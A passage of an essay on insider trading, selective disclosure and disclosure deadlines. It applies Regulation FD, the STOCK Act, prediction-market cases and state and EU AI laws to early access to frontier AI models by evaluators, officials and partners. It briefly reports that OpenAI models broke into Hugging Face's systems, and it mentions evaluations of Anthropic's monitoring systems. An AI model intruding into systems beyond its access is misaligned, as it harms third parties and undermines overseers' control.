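If her contract only requires her to keep the results confidential, she has Cuban's defence, since her trade disclosed nothing. If it also allows her to use the results only for the evaluation, her trade broke her promise to the developer, much as O'Hagan's trades breached his duty to his firm. If it forbids trading only in the developer's shares, she can argue, as Panuwat does, that nobody told her not to trade in other companies' shares. The SEC would still have to show that the news was material to the accounting company, although the falls in software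 and security shares during 2026 would help.

The recipient also produced the information herself by running tests, so she might argue that the developer never entrusted it to her. The contract should cover what a recipient discovers by using the model as well as what the developer tells her.

An independent researcher who has promised nothing is in a different position. In 2016 a security company, MedSec, found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet against the shares before publishing. The shares fell about 5% that day. Plenty of people thought this was distasteful, but MedSec owed St. Jude no duty of confidence. An early recipient of an AI model gets its advantage from the developer, so the developer can set conditions that would be unreasonable for a stranger. A suitable clause could read:

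> Until the information is public, the recipient will keep it confidential and use it only for the agreed work. The recipient will not use the information to trade in any company's securities or to bet in a prediction market, and will not help anyone else to do so. These duties also cover the recipient's own findings.

Fines alone are a weak way to enforce such a clause. Someone who makes a profit of G and has a probability p of paying a fine of 3G can expect to gain

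> G − 3pG = G(1 − 3p)

The expected profit from an illegal trade stays above zero as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in three. A tester also risks her job, and possibly prison, but a small trade in a company with no visible link to her work is hard to spot. Evaluators can improve the odds of catching such trades by requiring staff to clear their trades in advance, as banks and law firms commonly do.

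### What binds officials

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 confirmed that members of Congress, their staff, and federal employees owe the government and citizens a duty of trust regarding material nonpublic information they get through their jobs, even if they have signed no contract. A federal engineer who shorts a software company because of what they learned while testing an unreleased model breaches that duty. Members of Congress and senior officials must also report most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days.

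The STOCK Act's trading reports are of limited use for AI testing. Most of the technical staff who would run a model are too junior to have to file them, and the 45-day filing deadline is longer than the 30-day government review. The Act does not cover officials of other countries, so people at the UK AI Security Institute are bound instead by British insider-dealing law and their employment terms.

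Some leaks may also be harder to prosecute than others. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, an appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that a health agency's confidential plans to change its payment rates, which an official had leaked and investors had traded on, were not "property" under two fraud laws. A developer's unpublished test results are commercial information and look much more like property. But an official who tips a friend that the government is about to restrict a model, as it restricted Anthropic's in June 2026, is leaking a regulatory decision. The STOCK Act's duty still applies to that official, but prosecutors have fewer fraud laws to use.

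### Bets on release dates

People can also profit from AI news without buying shares. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. If a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a model comes out by Friday, somebody who knows that it will can turn $1,000 into $5,000. This works even if the launch date barely affects any company's share price, and even if the developer isn't publicly traded.

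OpenAI has fired an employee who used its confidential information in connection with prediction markets. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious. All were on OpenAI-related events since March 2023, including the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 that it would.

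Bets on the release of GPT-5.2 were smaller. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

None of this proves that the winners had inside information. Anyone who searches winning bets for suspicious accounts will find some, and enthusiasts do spot launches from public clues such as changes to a company's website. But a cluster of new accounts making the same large bet is harder to explain that way.

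The clearest legal case so far is against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer charged in May 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The data were the unpublished results of Google's "Year in Search", according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* adds that the same account had earlier won over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention Gemini, so the link to an AI release is weaker than the rest of the case. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss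 the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

The charges are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, but not securities fraud, because a contract about search results is not a share. Jay Clayton announced them as the US attorney in Manhattan and now leads the White House's AI task force, so at least one senior official in AI policy knows the problem well.

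The people in these AI cases are developers' employees or unknown account holders, and no case has come to light of an evaluator, official or partner betting on a model it received early. The nearest parallel comes from auditing, where outsiders also see a company's secrets by agreement. In *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, Tupikova (2026) reported in September on an employee of one of the world's largest auditors. Such bets come at the expense of whoever takes the other side, which was the SEC's complaint in 1999, and they give early recipients a reason to reveal through prices what they promised to keep quiet. The argument for tolerating them is that they make the odds more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information on this ground.

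### Logs, locked rooms and the Mythos breach

AI developers and governments try to control both who can access the model and what people do with news of it. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, subjects the government's early access to nondisclosure rules and "insider-risk" requirements, which are meant to protect against the government's own staff. The secure storage and detailed access logs that Axios described would implement some of these requirements.

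If a copy of the model or its output leaks, logs can narrow the search for the source to a few people. They are much less useful against an official who remembers a test score, because she can trade on it or tell a friend without opening the model again, and her last log entry looks like ordinary work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests further controls for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. The developer can vet them beforehand, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects, and limit what they take out of the building. A contract can also impose a cooling-off period, which would stop an evaluator from moving straight to a rival developer. These controls suit a small team better than a programme with hundreds of organisations, each with its own staff and contractors.

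In April 2026, soon after Anthropic began limiting Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's members and other selected organisations, unauthorised people gained access to the model through an outside vendor. A recipient that keeps to its contract can still expose a model if a supplier handles accounts carelessly.

The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. With invented numbers, suppose each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

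> 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one breach is about 87%. The risks are not independent, because one vendor may serve many recipients and a single mistake there could expose them all. A developer should therefore require each recipient to list the people and suppliers who will have access and extend the same terms to them. Recipients should also have to report a suspected breach within hours, so that the developer can at least switch off the right accounts.

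### When confidentiality protects the developer

A contract strict enough to prevent leaks can also prevent criticism. Analysts in the 1990s could write what they liked about a company, but many feared that a harsh report would get them excluded from the next meeting. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement has the same fear and may also need the developer's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's attempt to avoid this. Anthropic gave METR staff access like that of its own employees. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can examine this material and share their evidence and conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,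 reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

METR published its first large assessment under these arrangements on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. When METR used models from all developers instead, the 1.9 figure fell to 1.4. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

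Readers have to take a lot on trust. Still, METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it told readers about the redactions. Within days, a critic used METR's estimate to challenge Anthropic's own risk assessment. The analysts whom companies favoured in 1999 did not have to tell their readers what a company had asked them to leave out.

METR's earlier work shows how much the terms can vary. After David Rein's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and let only some METR staff see a redacted version. In May it published more detailed findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement does not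 harm a developer, and readers can use it to judge whether the redactions should worry them.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor may in principle refuse a delay, but the request still carries some weight because the assessor will want OpenAI's help with the next assessment.

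An evaluator's access can also be too narrow to support a firm conclusion. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues treat these limits as a reason for broader access. Until evaluators get it, they need to state plainly in their reports what they could not examine.

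### What evaluators should have to publish

Regulation FD's old exception for credit-rating agencies required the agencies to publish their ratings rather than promise confidentiality. Investors never saw the company's private figures, but they got a rating based partly on them.

There is some evidence that this worked. *Informational effects of regulation FD* (Philippe Jorion, Zhu Liu and Charles Shi, 2005) found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect. This is probably because analysts had lost access to companies' private information while the rating agencies kept theirs, so ratings gave investors more new information than before.

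Then the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for the ratings, and investors who saw only a letter grade could not easily tell that the reasoning behind it was poor. Regulation FD's exception for rating agencies ended in 2010. Companies could still brief the agencies under ordinary confidentiality agreements, so the change probably had little effect on who received what information, but it removed the only part of the regulation that made early access depend on telling the public something in return.

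AI evaluators should have to meet that condition and a stricter one, because a bare verdict that a model is "acceptable" would be as hard to check as a triple-A rating. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the scope of the work, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not followed. The developer could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions matter to its conclusions. Evaluators should also disclose who paid them and what access the developer refused. No agreement should stop them from reporting a crime or a serious danger to the authorities. SEC rules already forbid contracts that impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

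Publishing this much could show an attacker where a safeguard is weak, and a developer that expects embarrassment may offer less access next time. A right to redact the working details of an attack deals with most of the first problem. The risk of losing access is a reason to agree on the terms before the work starts, when neither side knows what the evaluator will find.

Publishing only some of the assessments would be worse than publishing short ones. Suppose a developer hires four evaluators, each with an even chance of reaching a favourable conclusion, and releases only the reports it likes. Even if the model deserves a mixed verdict, the chance of at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If evaluators announce each assessment when it begins, readers will notice if a report is missing.

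## Setting the head start and telling the public

Someone who receives information early usually has to keep it confidential until it is public. Somebody therefore has to decide when to publish it, and the contract has to define "public". Regulation FD settles both points for company news. The rules for frontier AI set several deadlines for telling officials but few for telling the public.

### A leak on a Friday evening

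An issuer that intentionally gives analysts material news must tell the public simultaneously, and one that does so by accident must tell the public promptly. Under eCFR's current *§ 243.101 Definitions*, a disclosure is intentional if the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the news was material and nonpublic, whether or not she planned to mention it. A finance chief who mentions a profit figure because she reasonably but wrongly believes it is already on the company's website has made an accidental disclosure.

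Suppose she does this over dinner with a fund manager at 7 pm on a Friday. The company's head of investor relations hears about it at 8 pm and knows that the figure is still secret. The company must publish as soon as it reasonably can, and no later than the later of these two times:

- 24 hours after he found out, which is 8 pm on Saturday;
- the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, which is 9:30 am on Monday.

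Monday is the later of the two times, so the company has at most 61½ hours. The SEC added the second of these to its original proposal because some leaks happen just before a weekend or holiday. The exchange is closed until Monday's deadline, so the fund manager can't sell there before the public hears.

The same leak at 8 pm on a Tuesday could be worse for investors. The 24-hour limit would end at 8 pm on Wednesday, which is later than Wednesday's opening, so the fund manager might have the information to himself for a whole trading day. The duty to publish as soon as reasonably practicable should usually prevent this, because a short press release takes less than a day to write. Some companies wanted only that flexible duty, but the SEC thought that a clear outer limit would benefit everyone.

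Stock exchange hours are a poor guide for timing AI news, because Bitcoin and prediction markets trade all weekend and hackers can attack hospitals then too.

### Where the public has to look

A company can always comply by submitting a Form 8-K, which the SEC posts online. Companies use this form to report important events between regular reports. A company can instead use any method, or combination of methods, that is "reasonably designed" to reach the public broadly without excluding anyone. In 2000, the SEC gave as examples a press release sent through a major news service, and a press conference or call announced with adequate notice and open to anyone.

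For planned news such as quarterly earnings, the SEC suggested that a company issue a press release with the results, announce the time of a call and how to join it, and then let the public listen. On the call, executives can discuss further details with analysts without making a selective disclosure.

The method also has to work for the particular company. If news services routinely ignore a small company's press releases, the company has to do more, perhaps by filing the form or contacting local newspapers. The SEC warned that it might be sceptical of a company that departed from its usual practice, for example by arranging a last-minute webcast to cover a private disclosure.

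In 2000 the SEC did not think that posting news on a company's own website was enough by itself to make it public. By 2008 it accepted that a website could be enough if it was a "recognized channel of distribution". That depends on whether the company has told investors to look there and whether they do.

The same question arose about social media in 2012. Just before 11 am on 3 July, Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that Netflix customers had watched more than a billion hours in June. In January the company had reported two billion hours for a whole quarter, so monthly viewing had risen by about half. More than 200,000 people, including analysts and shareholders, followed the page, but Netflix had never used it to announce company figures and issued no press release about the milestone. A technology blog reported the post about an hour later,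 but several mainstream financial outlets covered it only after the market had closed early at 1 pm. Netflix shares, already rising that morning, went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the next trading day's close, a gain of 16%.

The SEC (2013) investigated and decided not to bring a case. It concluded that an executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify, however many followers it has, unless the company has told investors beforehand that it may announce important news there. Without that notice, investors would have to monitor an ever-growing number of pages.

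AI developers announce news in blog posts, system cards and their executives' social media posts. Anyone who stumbled on Anthropic's draft post about Mythos in March 2026 could read it, but it was not public by the standard the SEC applied to Netflix. A developer can avoid this problem by naming one page for important safety notices and always posting them there first. It also needs to reach people who will never visit that page, such as a technician at a water utility, who is more likely to notice a warning from CISA or the pump manufacturer.

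### Ten seconds and two seconds

Even an official channel can favour some readers. The SEC posts company filings on EDGAR, its public database, and has also sent them to paying subscribers through a direct feed. In *Run EDGAR Run*, Jonathan Rogers, Douglas Skinner and Sarah Zechman (2017) compared when subscribers and the public received filings that reported insiders' trades in their own company's shares. Subscribers got more than half of the filings before the public did, about ten seconds earlier on average, and prices began to move before the filings appeared on the website. Subscribers had this head start even though the people who filed the reports had done nothing wrong.

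Thomson Reuters, which distributed the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, sold a shorter head start on it. The index is based on a survey of American households and can move the whole stock market. Customers who paid extra for a high-speed feed received it at 9:54:58, other subscribers at 9:55:00, and the public at 10:00. In *Early Peek Advantage?* (2017), Grace Xing Hu, Jun Pan and Jiang Wang studied trading in stock-index futures around these releases. Trading surged at 9:54:58, and prices finished adjusting within 200 milliseconds, a tenth of the two-second head start. Thomson Reuters suspended the early sale in July 2013, during an investigation by New York's attorney general.

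The study gives the arrangement's supporters a reasonable argument. By 9:55:00, everyone else was trading at prices that already reflected the news, so only the people who traded with the fast customers in that fraction of a second lost money. But they lost it to customers who had bought earlier access, the kind of advantage the SEC objected to in 1999.

A computer can trade on news in less than a second, while a hospital may need weeks to install an update. A developer therefore can't prevent early trading by shortening the head start. It has to rely on contracts that forbid trading and on keeping the group of recipients small. The length of the head start should depend on how long defenders need.

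### When further delay stops helping

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model finds a flaw in the pump controllers of 10,000 water utilities. The manufacturer quietly repairs the controllers at 7,000 utilities by day 30, 9,000 by day 60, and 9,200 by day 90. Each day there is a 1% chance that an attacker independently finds the flaw, or about 26% over 30 days. In the worst case, the attacker finds it at the start of the month and hits every unrepaired utility. Once the developer publishes the flaw, all attackers know about it, but half of the unrepaired utilities disconnect their controllers in time.

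| Decision | Expected number of utilities attacked |
|---|---|
| Publish on day 30 | 3,000 × ½ = 1,500 |
| On day 30, wait until day 60 | 0.26 × 3,000 + 0.74 × 1,000 × ½ = 1,150 |
| Publish on day 60 | 1,000 × ½ = 500 |
| On day 60, wait until day 90 | 0.26 × 1,000 + 0.74 × 800 × ½ = 556 |

The second month of secrecy protects 350 utilities, but the third exposes 56 more utilities than it protects, because repairs have nearly stopped by then while the chance of an attack has not changed. A real developer would not know these numbers in advance, but it could ask the manufacturer each week how many customers had installed the repair, and publish once that number levelled off.

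Security researchers often decide in advance how long they will keep a flaw private. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to release a repair. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the repair, so that users have time to install it. A fixed deadline will sometimes be too short for a difficult repair, but the maker cannot keep putting off the work.

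### Deadlines in AI rules

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) comes closer to an equal-timing rule than any other AI rule in force. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

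Under this law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. A developer that gives a model to chosen partners therefore has to publish the report by the time they get access, even if the public has to wait for the model. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so the developer can let METR or CAISI test it first without publishing anything.

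It can be hard to tell use from evaluation. According to Mosk's study of early access, Anthropic's launch partners were already using Mythos in March 2026, and Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. The report was arguably due when the partners got access if they were mainly searching their own products for flaws, but it was not yet due if they were mainly evaluating the model for Anthropic. Public accounts do not show which purpose was the main one.

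California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, so the theft of a model, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury.

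New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same public report and uses the same definition of deployment as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so prolonging the investigation does not extend the deadline. Both states measure catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and New York expressly excludes losses in share value, the harm that Regulation FD addresses.

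The official text of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) instead described the act as taking effect when the state opened its registration website on 10 November. Illinois has enacted a similar law that also starts in 2027.

The European Union relies more on reports to officials. Developers of general-purpose models can sign its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. They also have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure,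 and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must publish a summary of the risk report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

| Rules | What officials get | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to partners | Nothing required | Voluntary; detailed framework unpublished |
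| California SB 53 | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Transparency report by the time of deployment; anonymous incident data every year from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the same internal-use summaries | The same transparency report; anonymous incident data every year from 2028 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
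| EU Code of Practice | Risk report before the model goes on the market; the gravest incidents in two or five days | Summary of the risk report where necessary | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding |

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

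These rules do much less to inform the public about incidents than about new models. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 and nobody is in immediate danger. The developer must report it to New York by 9 am on Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The public might get no official information until the states publish their annual reports in January 2028, ten months later, and those reports will not identify the developer.

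Officials do not always hear first. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. An equal-timing rule would permit this, since officials and the public heard at the same time. Benifei's complaint is stronger if officials could have used an earlier warning to protect other companies.

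### Why thirty days does not limit the public's wait

Executive Order 14409 is the only one of the four that puts a number on the government's head start. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials can have a covered model for at most 30 days before the date on which its developer intends to share it with partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may still have to wait. If officials have the model for G days before the partners, and the partners have it for P days before the public, then

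> public's wait = G + P

The order limits G to 30 but sets no limit on P. Two releases from 2026 suggest how long P might be. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before the public did. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded model of the same class, 63 days later. If officials got a covered model on 1 March and took the full 30 days, the dates would be as follows.

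| Stage | Partner stage like GPT-5.6's | Partner stage like Mythos Preview's |
|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | 1 March | 1 March |
| Partners get access | 31 March | 31 March |
| Public gets access | 13 April | 2 June |
| Public's total wait | 43 days | 93 days |

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public at all, so even 93 days is not a maximum.

The public would wait more than 90 days if a partner stage like Mythos Preview's followed the 30-day period. That is longer than the mandatory 90-day review the White House had earlier considered, though the comparison is rough, since partners might also have gone first after that review. The 30 days is also a maximum, so officials can finish early.

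Delays could lengthen even the government's part of the head start, because the order counts back from the date the developer plans to release the model to partners. If the developer postpones that release by two weeks, officials who got access on 1 March will have had the model for 44 days by the time partners get it, and nothing in the order requires them to stop using it during the delay. Officials may also know about the model much earlier, because a developer can ask whether the order covers it while still building it.

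A better rule would set a deadline, counted from the day the first outsider gets access, for telling the public that the model exists and roughly what it can do. The model itself could stay restricted for longer. California's law already requires much of this once partners begin to use a model, but not while officials are only testing it.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

None of these deadlines appears to have required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the public about the weaknesses they had found in the internet's cryptography. The companies had not deployed the models, and they reported no injuries or attacks that would make the findings a critical safety incident. Executive Order 14409 covers access to models, not discoveries made with them. The companies and the government therefore decided the timing themselves.

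| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Researchers at the two companies separately find the weaknesses, and the companies tell the US government |
| End of November | Rumours spread that AI is close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with consequences for encryption |
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, unrelated to the secret findings |
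| Wednesday 2 December | The NSA urges a faster change of encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies |
| Saturday 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries |

The two companies that discovered the weaknesses and six other technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call on 2 December, according to Caputo and colleagues. The other six probably knew an announcement was coming, but nobody has said how much they knew about the weaknesses.

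The government published two notices that day. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They could both be accurate, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But the public had to wait three days for the companies to explain what they had found.

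Cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Nobody can say how much the secret findings contributed, because investors were also reacting to the rumours and to Anthropic's unrelated attack. Bitcoin's owners had particular reason to worry because they authorise payments using elliptic-curve cryptography, and the companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect it.

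The companies' reassurance on Saturday also moved prices. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, or about 3%, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Someone who knew about the announcement in advance could have bought $1 million of bitcoin, sold near the top, and made roughly $32,000. There is no evidence that anyone did. Shareholders had the rest of the weekend to read the statement before the stock market opened, but bitcoin was already trading when it came out.

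### What a partial notice can do

In their statement, the companies told defenders what to do without telling attackers exactly where to look. They urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several years but now plan to finish by mid-2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent.

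An early warning can be valuable even if nobody can yet carry out an attack. A spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, once they know how. The companies have not said whether the new weaknesses make that possible. If they do, every month before an organisation changes its encryption adds to the messages at risk.

The notice also helps attackers a little, because they now know that a search with a strong AI model can succeed, that the weaknesses are in the mathematics and not in faulty software, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. But two companies had already found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American labs "are not the only research labs". A higher chance that someone else will find a weakness weakens the case for keeping even its existence secret.

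The case for withholding the methods is much stronger, but the companies have not said how long they will withhold them. If they release them only after protecting their own systems, the public could wait another 207 days, from 5 December 2026 to 30 June 2027. Many slower organisations would still be exposed then, so the companies might reasonably wait longer. They could at least announce a date when they will review the decision and tell the public the result.

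Project Zero offers a precedent. Since July 2025 it has published a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to the software's maker. The notice lists the maker, the product and the repair deadline, but no technical details. Anthropic and OpenAI could not safely name the affected algorithms, but a review date would reveal nothing sensitive.

The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the government's head start was. California's law lets developers redact their public reports for security, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the original for five years. That requirement does not cover the joint statement, in which the companies identify what they are withholding but do not explain how the dates would help an attacker.

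The companies may have a good reason for withholding the dates, which could reveal how quickly an unreleased model found the weaknesses. They could record the dates in a document and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, as Anthropic did for unrepaired software flaws in April, so that outsiders could check the dates later. They would need a fingerprinting method that the new weaknesses do not affect.

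## Enforcing the rule, and the AI developers it already binds

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD's deadlines for telling the public. If a finance chief privately tells a fund manager about a bad quarter, and the manager sells shares to an ordinary investor that afternoon, the investor cannot sue the company for breaking the rule.

### What the SEC can do and shareholders cannot

The SEC chose this arrangement because it feared that the threat of private lawsuits would deter executives from even harmless conversations with outsiders. Investors usually base such lawsuits on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. Under Regulation FD, therefore, a company does not break Rule 10b-5 merely by failing to make a disclosure that only Regulation FD requires.

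This protection is narrow. An executive who tips an analyst for a personal benefit can still be liable under *Dirks*, and a company can still be liable if its public announcement is false or leaves out something important. A listed AI developer therefore faces a greater risk of shareholder suits over a misleading system card than over a selective briefing.

The SEC can use its own administrative process to order a company to "cease and desist" from further violations, or ask a federal court for an injunction, a money penalty, or both. It can also pursue the individuals responsible. It decided that a violation should not stop a company from using shorter forms to issue new shares, since losing them would have hurt innocent shareholders and employees.

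The SEC also has to prove knowledge or recklessness by the speaker if the disclosure was deliberate, or, if it was accidental, by the senior official who found out and did not promptly tell the public.

### The two Siebel cases

The SEC settled its first three Regulation FD cases on the same day in November 2002 and published a report on a fourth company (SEC, 2002). The best known case involved Siebel Systems, a business software company. In October 2001, its chief executive was gloomy about business on a public call. Three weeks later, he was much more positive at an invitation-only technology conference in California. Some of the audience bought Siebel shares or told others who did. The shares closed about 20% higher that day.

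According to the SEC's *Siebel Systems, Inc.* (2002), the chief executive knew his remarks drew on material nonpublic information, and the head of investor relations knew nobody would broadcast the conference but did not tell him. Siebel paid $250,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The other two companies, Raytheon and Secure Computing, accepted orders but paid no fine. Dorsey's *Regulation FD Update* (2002) explains that the fourth, Motorola, avoided a case because it relied in good faith on mistaken advice from its own lawyer.

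Penalties soon rose. The drug company Schering-Plough agreed to pay $1 million in 2003, according to CRN's *Siebel Charged With Violating SEC Rule*.

In 2004 the SEC sued Siebel again. On 30 April 2003 the company's finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, had met an institutional investor and then attended a private dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. The SEC's complaint, *Siebel Systems, Inc., Kenneth A. Goldman and Mark D. Hanson*, alleges that he was more upbeat about sales than the company had recently been in public. The investor, which had bet against Siebel by shorting 108,200 shares, closed that position and bought 114,200 shares. Siebel's shares closed about 8% higher the next day.

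Every company the SEC had previously accused of breaking Regulation FD had settled, but Siebel fought the second case against it and won. District Judge Daniels (2005) dismissed the case, *S.E.C. v. Siebel Systems, Inc*, on 1 September 2005. He objected to how the SEC had searched for small differences between Goldman's private remarks and the company's public ones. Mondaq's *Court Finds SEC's Enforcement Action Against Siebel Systems Was Overly Aggressive Interpretation* quotes his concern that such scrutiny would force executives to "become linguistic experts". According to Perkins Coie's *Too Fine a Point*, he also held the SEC to its assurance in 2000 that it would focus on clear violations and not second-guess close calls.

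The investor's trades show that at least one professional took Goldman's remarks seriously, but not that a reasonable investor would have, because a professional may trade on an unimportant remark after combining it with his own research.

### Whether the dismissal changed what managers did

Treasury & Risk (2005) reported that lawyers expected the ruling to make little difference, because executives had become used to watching what they said in private and the decision came only from a trial court.

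Two later studies suggest that the lawyers were wrong. Allee, Bushee and colleagues (2022), in *Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation*, argue that the ruling effectively reversed the rule's early success. They checked whether institutions that trade frequently sold unusually large amounts of a company's shares in the quarter before a major fall in its earnings. Such sales could mean that someone had warned the institutions.

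The institutions sold early in 1995–1999, before Regulation FD, but not in 2001–2004, when the rule was new. They sold early again from late 2005 to 2009, after the Siebel ruling.

Trading might have become better informed over those years, so the researchers compared companies that had kept their conference calls closed to the public before 2000 with companies that had opened theirs. Keeping calls closed suggests that a company liked to disclose selectively. *Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation* (Allee, 2019) reports that the early selling returned only at companies that had held closed calls. It also returned only at companies that attended investor conferences, where managers can meet investors privately.

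After the ruling, only institutions with large holdings sold early, whereas in the 1990s those with smaller holdings had done so too. Managers may have decided that a private conversation was worth the legal risk only with a major shareholder. If so, the weakened rule left small professional investors worse off relative to large ones than they had been with no rule.

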